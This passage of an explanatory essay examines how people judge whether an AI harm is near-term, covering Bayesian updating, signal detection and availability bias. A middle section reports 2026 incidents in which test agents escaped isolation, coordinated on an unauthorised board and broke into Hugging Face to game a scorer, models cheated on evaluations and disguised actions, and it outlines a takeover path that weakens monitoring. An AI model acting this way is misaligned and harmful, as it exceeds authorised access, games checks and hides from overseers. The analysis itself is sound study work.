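# How judgements of which AI harms are near-term shift, and how to set the threshold

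## What makes an AI harm "near-term"

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already cause some harms, and researchers expect others. Writers on the subject usually sort these harms by time. A harm is near-term if somebody judges it likely enough, within a stated number of years, to need action now. A typical example is a hiring program that marks down applications from women. Other harms are called long-term, speculative or farfetched, and the usual example is a future AI system that its makers can no longer correct or switch off.

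Sorting AI harms into "near-term" and "long-term" matters because research money and political attention are limited, but the people who do it have never agreed on a rule. The two terms came into common use during a dispute between two groups of researchers, and they are still closely associated with it.

### How the two camps formed

Worry about very capable machines predates the division between near-term and long-term factions. The mathematician I.J. Good warned in 1965 that a machine able to improve itself could leave human intelligence far behind. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the division to the years that followed, when early predictions of human-level machines failed, the field entered a lean period known as the AI winter, and most researchers turned to narrow, practical tasks. Many of them began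 to avoid discussing human-level AI for fear of losing respectability.

Two developments in the 2010s reopened the matter. Deep learning, a way of training large neural networks on data, began to produce useful systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis and driving. This raised interest in present-day AI and made the grander projections seem less far-fetched. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Bill Gates and Elon Musk publicly repeated the warning.

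Many AI researchers reacted badly to this, as Baum (2016) reported. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, had compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called it a distraction from discrimination that machine-learning systems were already producing. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, argued that superintelligence was more than 25 years off and so did not deserve attention now. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that an event that far away can still be worth preparing for.

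Baum calls the two sides presentists and futurists. In his account, presentists wanted attention on the problems of existing systems and their immediate successors, such as discrimination, military uses, unsafe cars and medical devices, and lost jobs. Their reasons were partly moral and partly about method, since nobody can test a claim about a machine that does not exist. Some futurists wanted to build general intelligence. Others argued from ethics that if all lives count equally, future lives count too. Because there may be vastly more future lives than present ones, they thought a technology that could end or redirect civilisation deserved attention even if the chance was small and the date centuries away. Baum notes the irony that the same principle of equality underlies opposition to racial bias.

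The two sides disagreed about facts, and they also differed greatly on how likely a harm had to be before they would act. Almost any probability above zero was enough for the ethical futurists, while the presentists wanted something close to a working example.

The dispute flared up again in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collected the reactions. The legal scholar Ryan Calo wanted the attention on privacy, bias and environmental damage, which were actually happening, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called existential risk a fantasy. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover.)

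In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take a more recent and milder version of the present-harms position. They accept that long-term risks are real but object to the arithmetic used to prioritise them. They argue that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by near-endless future generations gives a result that outweighs every present concern, even though the 1% was only somebody's opinion.

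### Four scales under one phrase

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argued that "near-term" conflates four separate questions: how advanced the AI system is, when the impact occurs, how certain and well understood the problem is, and how extreme the harm would be. The answer to each falls on a continuous scale, and a harm can be at one end of one scale and the opposite end of another.

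Their evidence comes from published definitions. In a 2017 guide to AI policy careers, for instance, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by timing, as those that society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is much more advanced. Under these definitions, a harm that today's software will cause in forty years is neither near-term nor long-term.

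This mixing also leads people to misunderstand what they disagree about. Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI being imminent. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now.

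Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capability and timing as two meanings of "near-term", and certainty and extremity as motives for caring more about one kind of harm than another. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) lists six dimensions, adding feasibility and urgency, and notes that what counts as near-term changes over time.

Here are four much-discussed harms with a rough place on each scale. Several of the entries are open to argument.

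| Harm | How advanced the system is | When the impact falls | How certain it is | How extreme it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Today's systems, often simple ones | Now, though the effect on careers can last decades | High | Serious for the people it rejects; no threat to a whole society by itself |
| Election deepfakes (fabricated video or audio) | Today's video and voice generators | Now; damage to public trust builds more slowly | High that fakes circulate, much lower on whether they change results | From one candidate's reputation to a disputed national result |
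| AI-assisted cyberattack | Today's systems, with worse attacks possible as they improve | Now and over the coming years | High that attackers use AI, low on how bad the worst attack would be | From one company's losses to the failure of a power grid |
| Loss of control over AI systems | In most accounts, systems well beyond today's | Unknown; estimates run from a few years to many decades | Low, and experts dispute it | Up to human extinction |

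Biased hiring software and loss of control are at opposite ends of all four scales. The two camps often argue from examples like these, which may be why a two-way division seemed natural. The harms in the middle rows don't follow this pattern. A cyberattack that takes down a power grid needs no great leap in technology and could come soon, but its likelihood is hard to quantify and the damage could be enormous. The rows can also overlap. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into outside organisations' computers during tests, and those events involved both cyberattack and loss of control.

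### Cases the division handles badly

Some effects of current AI systems will arrive late. Baum's example is the B-52H bomber, a 1960s aircraft that the United States plans to fly through the 2050s. AI already helps bombers with targeting, and a program installed today could still be running in thirty years, just as American nuclear weapon systems were still using 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s when a 2016 report examined them. Prunkl and Whittlestone give slower and more diffuse examples. Data-hungry software may change what people expect of privacy, and unfair automated decisions may lead to inequality that later generations cannot undo. All of these harms are near-term if classified by the system that causes them, but many are not if classified by when the damage occurs.

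A topic usually treated as long-term can also turn out to be near-term. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, is the standard long-term topic. But in surveys, some AI researchers have given quite early estimates of when AGI will arrive, while others have given late ones. If the early estimates are right, AGI will arrive in the near term.

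*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) presents a harder case. It distinguishes the familiar *decisive* catastrophe, one abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The paper compares the accumulative path to climate change, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

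The mechanism has four stages. A disturbance starts, for example with an error in an automated trading system. It spreads to connected systems. Feedback then amplifies it, as when one program relies on another's faulty output. Finally, the network reaches a tipping point, where a small change produces a large and sudden one. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, security failures, mass surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations reinforce one another. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and propaganda tailored to each reader has made public argument almost impossible.

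The 40% is an assumption in a story, not a forecast. The story shows that such a path is coherent, but not how probable it is. Kasirzadeh also does not specify the critical threshold for accumulated harm, and suggests only that setting it should involve risk assessment, historical precedent, expert opinion and regular updating.

Still, the argument is a problem for any procedure that judges harms one at a time. Each harm in the story is a familiar social problem of moderate size, most have already begun, and they are extreme only in combination. An official who asks of each harm whether it could be catastrophic will answer no every time and miss the catastrophe they add up to. Loi and colleagues make a related complaint using a different causal chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, and weakened democracy leads to a failure to cooperate against larger threats. They suspect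 that analysts neglect such chains because short causal paths are easier to model, though they admit that this suspicion needs empirical research.

### Proposals to bridge or replace the division

The mildest proposal is to keep both sets of concerns and treat them as connected. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that today's research directions, policies and collaborations could shape long-term outcomes, so people who care about the distant future should look at the present. People who work on present problems could, in turn, use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. This is a reason for the two camps to talk to each other, but it doesn't help decide which harm should come first.

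In 2018, Baum proposed redrawing the factions so that the main division is between researchers who pursue AI for its intellectual interest and those who pursue it for the good of society. In 2020, he proposed the medium-term hypothesis, which holds that the near-term and long-term camps both have reason to care about a period between the two. This period would be early enough for presentists to think clearly about and late enough to influence the arrival of human-level AI. He acknowledges that the hypothesis may be wrong. The middle period could be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for the long-term camp, and this becomes more likely the longer the period lasts.

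Parson, Re, Solow-Niederman and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence in strategic context*, complained that researchers neglect the middle ground between present harms and human-level AI, in which AI might transform societies while remaining mostly under human control. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead. Its reasoning starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and that by the time they are plain it is often too late to change them. Work on present harms tends to be reactive. For example, concern about algorithmic bias spread after journalists exposed racial bias in software that rated prisoners for parole. But work on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide decisions this year. The range of 5 to 15 years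 is meant as a compromise, and it has the merit of specifying an actual period.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose working around the disagreement without resolving it. They borrow from constitutional law the notion of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a practical measure without agreeing on why it is right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about partly in this way. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical need is urgent. Stix and Maas suggest using them for norms on publishing risky research, rules for military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on technology that manipulates or monitors citizens. They acknowledge that these agreements can break when circumstances change, cut short a conversation that would have produced a better policy, or decay into vague principles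 that bind nobody. They also concede that the proposal assumes AI issues are already urgent enough to justify it. That is one of the points in dispute, so the proposal still has to assume a threshold.

Sætra and Danaher think ordinary risk management would be enough. A competent board at a chemical company plans both for a spill next month and for threats to the survival of its whole business model. They use a risk matrix, which plots likelihood against impact. They tentatively rate bias as very high likelihood and lower impact, and runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, but stress that proper analysis might move either. The effort spent on a risk should be proportional to its level, and an organisation may tolerate the risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or end the activity that causes it. An organisation can therefore reasonably acknowledge a risk but tolerate it for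 now, an option the two-way division did not allow.

Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to refuse to fill in the matrix, such as the linguist Emily Bender, who regards talk of extinction as a tactic of the powerful. Loi and colleagues say that dialogue is impossible while one side's method gives preventing extinction overwhelming weight. Their objection has some force against a matrix that simply multiplies likelihood by impact, but less against asking people how likely they think a harm is, and by when.

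### Incidents, hazards, near misses and the threshold

Calling a harm near-term requires terms for what has happened and what has not. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, supplies some of these terms. It defines an **incident** as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Under this broad definition, a hiring program that works as its designers intended still causes an incident if its use breaches employment law.

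A **hazard** is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. The OECD also defines a serious hazard as one that, in wording reported by the trade association techUK, "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster". Whether something counts as a hazard therefore depends almost entirely on how "plausibly" is interpreted, and the word has no numerical probability attached.

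A **near miss** is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or because a safeguard held. The 2024 paper's definitions of potential harm cover hazards and serious hazards but not near misses, although an earlier OECD (2023) survey of terminology had distinguished all three. Safety-critical industries study near misses closely, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from such industries for lessons on how the United States might collect reports about AI. In the hiring program example, an undetected bias in software nobody has used yet is a hazard. If a manager spots it minutes before the rejection letters go out, that is a near miss, and once the letters arrive it is an incident.

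These terms describe events. Whether a harm is near-term is a judgement about the future, and it needs two further quantities. The **horizon** is the period over which someone judges the likelihood, such as five years. The **near-term threshold** is the level of likelihood or evidence at which a harm stops counting as farfetched. Write *p*(*T*) for the probability that a given harm, of a given size, happens within *T* years, and θ for the threshold. The harm is near-term when

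*p*(*T*) ≥ θ.

A likelihood threshold means little without a time horizon. Suppose a harm has a steady 2% chance of occurring in any year. The chance that it occurs at least once in *T* years is 1 − 0.98^*T*, or about 10% over five years and 40% over twenty-five. Someone with a threshold of 20% should therefore call the same harm farfetched on the shorter horizon and near-term on the longer one. Etzioni gave a horizon of sorts, 25 years, but no likelihood threshold, while the ethical futurists had a threshold (anything above zero) but no horizon.

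Stix and Maas list differing thresholds of probability among the sources of the division, along with disagreement about what counts as evidence. Some researchers see the failures of present systems as small-scale versions of what more advanced AI would do, and others think this extrapolation is unwarranted. Two people can therefore read the same incident report and assign different values of *p*, or agree on *p* and differ on θ. When someone comes to see a harm they once thought farfetched as near-term, they may have new evidence, which changes *p*, or be using a different time horizon. They may also have lowered θ, so that they require less evidence than before.

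## How far one incident should change a judgement

Suppose an official calls cyberattacks by AI agents farfetched in June and near-term in August, using a five-year horizon both times. Either the likelihood *p* rose because of something the official learned in July, or the threshold θ for calling a harm near-term fell. Someone who hears only the two judgements can't tell which happened. But Bayes' rule gives how far evidence should move *p*, and psychologists have a way to detect a change in θ.

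### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine an earlier belief with new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. An event that was equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the judgement, however dramatic it was.

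Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that some risk is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then an incident occurs that is three times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. This triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The harm now counts as near-term if the analyst's threshold is 20%, but still counts as farfetched if the threshold is 30%.

A month later a second report of the same kind arrives. If it were independent of the first, the analyst could multiply the odds by three again and reach 50%. But if both incidents involved similar models in similarly faulty tests, then given the first incident, the second was likely whether or not the risk is real. Its ratio might be only 1.2, which takes the analyst to about 29%. Most of the difference would come from counting the same causes twice. In the extreme case of ten newspaper articles about one event, nine may have a ratio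 of almost exactly 1.

The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Against Learning from Dramatic Events* (2024), used this kind of calculation to argue that a single event should usually change beliefs very little. His main example was whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He imagined somebody who gives equal weight to two theories. Under the first, the chance that a lab leak causes a pandemic in any decade is 33%, and under the second it is 10%. This person puts the chance for the next decade at about 21%. Proof that COVID-19 was a leak would raise their confidence in the first theory from 50% to 76%, but would raise the forecast only to 27.5%. Proof that it wasn't a leak would lower the forecast to about 20%. The likelihood ratio for a leak is 3.3 in this example, yet the forecast rises by only six or seven points, because even the more optimistic theory already put the chance of a leak at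 10%.

Alexander concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, unless their threshold lies between the two figures. He also describes how people change their views too much after a single event. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, critics urged the effective altruism movement to call out deceptive executives early, without waiting for proof, but after OpenAI's board failed to remove its chief executive, the lesson became never to accuse an executive without proof.

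He allows for exceptions when an event exposes a flaw in the model behind the forecast, or when it had seemed so improbable that even one occurrence calls for a big change. These exceptions matter for AI because most people had never estimated how often AI agents would break out of a test. A first case could reasonably change their judgement a lot, but it should hardly change that of a specialist who had been expecting one.

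Alexander thinks dramatic events matter more for coordination than for belief. Hollywood insiders knew about sexual abuse long before the allegations against Harvey Weinstein, but afterwards everyone knew that everyone else knew, which made a campaign against it possible. If he is right, the pauses and bills that followed the AI incidents of 2026 may partly be the work of people who were already worried and saw a chance to act.

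The weak point in all these calculations is the likelihood ratio. To say that an incident is three times as likely if a risk is real, somebody has to estimate how often such incidents would happen if the risk were not real. The disagreement in 2026 was about that estimate.

### When the threshold moves instead

Signal detection theory began with studies of perception, in which a listener has to say whether a faint tone was present. Each trial leaves the listener with some impression of loudness, and the listener answers yes if the impression exceeds a cutoff called the criterion. A yes when there was a tone is a hit, and a yes when there was none is a false alarm. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to use the two rates together to separate how well the listener hears from how readily the listener says yes:

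*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is zero for someone who can't tell signal from noise and increases as they get better at telling them apart. The criterion, *c*, is zero for someone who has no bias towards yes or no, and negative for someone biased towards yes.

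Scenarios of AI harm can take the place of the tones. Raters say which scenarios will happen within a stated horizon, and researchers later record whether each one did. In this example, one group of raters does this before a widely reported incident, and a similar group does it afterwards. The figures are invented.

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
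| Before the incident | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| After the incident | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |

The second group anticipated 85% of the harms that came about, more than the first group did, but it also said yes to half of the scenarios that never happened. Its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell real dangers from imaginary ones, was almost the same as the first group's. It anticipated more harms because it had a lower threshold for saying yes.

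Researchers in other fields have found the distinction useful. In the 1940s, radiologists were troubled to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this was partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found the reverse of the pattern in the table. People in a hurry got worse at telling true news from false but did not become more inclined to give one answer or the other. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (2026) applies the same method to health news.

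Lowering the threshold can be justified. Juries convict on less evidence when the sentence is lenient, and this seems reasonable, because a wrongful conviction then does less damage. The best threshold depends on how common real cases are and how much harm each kind of error does. The shift in the table would be right if a missed danger now did about 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm, where the two had been equally harmful before. It would also be right if the raters had reason to expect about 63% of the scenarios to come true instead of half. People who have lowered their threshold after an incident can defend it by saying which of these changed, but if they can't, the incident has probably just frightened them.

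*d′* is a pure measure of sensitivity only if the impressions left by real and unreal cases both follow normal curves with the same spread. Otherwise *d′* can change when only the criterion has moved. Researchers can't check this assumption with yes-or-no answers, so they would do better to ask for graded likelihoods. They also need to know how the scenarios turned out, so they must either wait for the horizon to pass or use past cases that the raters don't know about.

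### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers usually can't wait five years to score survey answers. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need outcomes. Respondents rate their own situation, then use the same scale to rate several invented people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so differences in their ratings show differences in how they use the scale. In the best-known example, respondents in China claimed more say in their government than respondents in Mexico did, even though Mexico held competitive elections. The order reversed once the researchers used the vignettes to correct for how each group used the scale.

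For AI risk, a vignette could describe a harm that specialists agree has a 5% chance of happening within five years, and state how many people it would injure. Pollsters would ask one sample before an incident and a comparable sample afterwards whether this harm is farfetched or near-term. The description fixes *p*, so if more people answer "near-term" after the incident, θ has fallen. If answers about the vignette stay the same while answers about real AI risks change, people have changed their estimate of *p* for those risks.

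The method assumes that respondents apply the same standard to the vignette as to the real question, and that they all understand the vignette in the same way. The second assumption is less likely to hold after an incident. A story about an agent that gets out of a test may alarm readers more in August than in June because they now know what can follow. Stating the probability outright avoids much of this problem, if respondents accept the number.

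No published survey about AI risk appears to have used anchoring vignettes. A poll that measures only how worried people are can't separate the two explanations. A cruder check is to ask people about harms largely unrelated to the incident. If a break-in by AI agents also makes people think deepfakes are more likely to change an election result, their threshold has probably moved.

### The agent incidents of 2026

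In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but many got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

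Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the breach the next day, and made its role public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But among 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

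Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test, which the first accounts said they were stealing. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained improperly, and they mostly searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their assignment, and a few refused to join.

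The behaviour had started two months earlier, in a spreadsheet exercise rather than a hacking test. On 8 May an agent tried and failed to break through a restriction on files it needed for the exercise. By 26 May other agents had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI saw some of this. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test run in which agents were using a shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

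OpenAI's production safeguards were not running during the test. The company later found that its usual ChatGPT setup can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) describes two earlier cases at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In one, a model called Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking, and a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words produced text about hiding the evidence. In the other, Mythos got onto the open internet and described how in posts on obscure public websites. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed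 that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how often this kind of behaviour occurs in a simulation, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards off. In 29.2% of runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In the OECD's terms, the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations were incidents, while the simulated attacks are evidence of a hazard because they harmed nobody.

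### What the incidents are evidence for

The events bear most directly on the hypothesis that AI agents will take harmful actions nobody authorised. Some commentators doubted that they supported even this hypothesis. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue*, argued that systems in this test are built to get past restrictions and into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, said that people had set a test that rewarded reaching a goal, relaxed the controls, and underestimated the model. On this view the incident has a low likelihood ratio, because an obedient system given a hacking task would have behaved similarly.

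The August reports weaken this argument. A spreadsheet exercise is not a hacking task, and the agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. The UK simulations also weaken it, because the attacks there were outside the assignment too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took a reasonable middle position in Scientific American. He thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it implies that the model had developed malicious goals.

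The word affects how people estimate the ratio. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects to descriptions of agents that "wanted" an answer key, and points out that a virus coordinates complex processes in the body without wanting anything. A reader who pictures a resentful machine will think the incident is strong evidence of hostile intent. The logs don't support that picture, but they do show unauthorised action, which can cause harm with or without hostile intent.

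The evidence is also strong for a second hypothesis, weak containment. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of machine autonomy lets the company avoid responsibility. The missed warnings in May and June support her first claim. But a failure of containment doesn't rule out a failure in the model. According to CyberScoop's report on the incident, OpenAI itself concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security.

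The amount of evidence depends on the number of separate events. The 1,200 agents shared the same training, test and message board, so they don't count as 1,200 separate pieces of evidence. The OpenAI and METR reports describe the same event, and METR's report mainly makes the facts in OpenAI's more certain. Anthropic's cases add more evidence because they involve another company's models, although faulty test set-ups were a common cause. The UK results come from an outside tester and include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which news reports of break-ins usually omit.

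Unauthorised break-ins by AI agents have already happened at two leading developers within a few months, so an official with a five-year horizon should now treat them as near-term at almost any threshold, even after discounting for shared causes. The case is weaker for products the public uses, because the July agents ran without the usual protections.

Human extinction is much further from what happened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI takeover within some period requires three steps: agents act against their developers' wishes on a large scale, stay hidden from them for a long time, and then gain power over governments and armies. If these steps have probabilities of 30%, 20% and 5%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of a takeover is 0.3%. If the July incident raises the first probability to 95%, the total rises to 0.95%. That is about three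 times as high but still under 1%, and a takeover need not end in extinction.

Someone who had already put the first step at 90% would hardly change their judgement. Alexander took a similar view of the incident, calling its two ingredients, cheating on tests and strong hacking ability, "priced in". There had already been signs of cheating. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's evaluation that METR could not confidently measure its abilities. Alexander still thought the incident was important evidence against the belief that language models only imitate human text and so have no goals to pursue in unintended ways. Even Marcus, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, wrote in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people were right to be concerned.

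Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, makes the strongest case for a large update. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), which gives her personal view, she judges the incident to be "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier. That cheating had typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, hundreds of agents kept joint projects going after individual runs had ended. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined.

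Cotra expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. She thinks they could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and eventually control its AI development while governments came to depend on it. In her view, the incident is evidence about more than the first step in the calculation above. If it also raised the second probability from 20% to 50%, the total would be about 2.4%, eight times the original figure.

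There are good reasons to move less than that. The disguised actions investigators found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automatic scorer, not people. Cotra grants that the agents were hardly trying to be stealthy, but she thinks they easily could have been. Her "50%" has no defined scale, so it can't be converted into a likelihood. Tasks with no known solution, heavy reasoning effort and missing monitors explain much of what happened, even if the agents had no ambition beyond the test. They explain the sacrifices less well, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to risk it for others. The sacrifices may be the best evidence in the records for Cotra's side.

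METR had set out in advance what investigators should establish after an incident like this. Its list included whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The investigation that was agreed with OpenAI did not cover that question. The answer would probably be better evidence of how likely a takeover is than another break-in of the same kind would be.

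## How memory and repetition move the threshold

Bayes' rule gives how much an incident should change a judgement, but most people who hear that AI agents have broken into a company never estimate a likelihood ratio. They go by what comes to mind and what they are used to. Psychologists and economists have studied these habits for about fifty years, mostly with word lists, diseases, floods and spacecraft. Some of the habits change the estimated likelihood *p* without good evidence, others change the threshold θ, and their effects don't all go in the same direction.

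### Ease of recall

Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described this habit in *Availability* and tested it in ten studies. In one, people listened to a recorded list of 39 well-known names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other listeners wrote down as many names as they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

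Availability, or judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, usually works well because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when examples are memorable for some reason other than frequency. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. Suicidal patients are memorable, so the clinician compares the new patient with them and forgets the many depressed patients who never made an attempt. An official could make the same mistake about a new AI agent by comparing it with the agents that attacked Hugging Face and forgetting the far larger number in the same test that took no part.

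Repetition matters too. In experiments that Tversky and Kahneman review, people thought a word had appeared more often when its repetitions were spread through a list than when they were close together. People also overestimated how often associated words, such as "lion" and "tiger", had appeared as a pair. These experiments used words rather than news reports. If the results carry over, four break-ins disclosed over four months will seem like more than four disclosed in one week, and readers who already associate clever machines with hostile ones will remember more hostile intent than the reports contained.

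Tversky and Kahneman speculated, but did not test in their paper, that people judge an event with no precedent to be likely if they can easily imagine a plausible story leading to it. They suggested that these stories tend to be simple, with only a few things changing at once. Films have made a takeover by a single superintelligent machine easy to picture. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, in which many moderate harms reinforce one another, is much harder to picture, so people may underrate it whatever its true probability.

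They also quote a 1962 study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Remembering those floods had made managers take the risk seriously, but only for floods of a size they had already seen. Officials might similarly prepare for another break-in like the one at Hugging Face and for nothing worse.

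*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked Americans how many people died each year from 41 causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also seemed to exaggerate sensational causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and to underrate quiet ones, such as asthma and diabetes. The online essay *Availability*, from Read the Sequences, recounts that respondents thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. Newspaper coverage had a similar slant. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but the newspaper the researchers studied reported it 9.6 times as often. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people could not correct for these biases even when told to avoid them.

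Textbooks presented this as proof that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk. Pachur's *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024) has since weakened the case considerably. Nobody had tested the pattern statistically, so Pachur reanalysed the American data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. For each cause of death, he compared its rank by actual deaths with its rank in the media and in people's estimates.

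The media over-reported dramatic causes in all three countries, but people overestimated them relative to undramatic ones only in the original American data. Across the three datasets, the results were about seven times as probable if drama had no effect on people's estimates as if it had one. The estimates followed the number of cases people knew of among their family, friends and acquaintances much more closely than they followed media coverage.

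Pachur doesn't reject availability, but he thinks people discount examples from sources they consider unrepresentative. He also grants that the media may affect how worried people are even when it doesn't affect their estimates of frequency. If news raises worry without changing those estimates, people may be lowering θ while *p* stays the same.

Applied to AI, Pachur's result suggests that people will judge a harm common if it has happened to somebody they know. A cousin who lost money to a cloned voice may influence their judgement more than a month of headlines about escaped agents. But Pachur studied familiar causes of death. When nobody knows a victim of a harm, people may have only the news to go on, and his findings don't show how much weight they would give that news.

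### Dread and unfamiliarity

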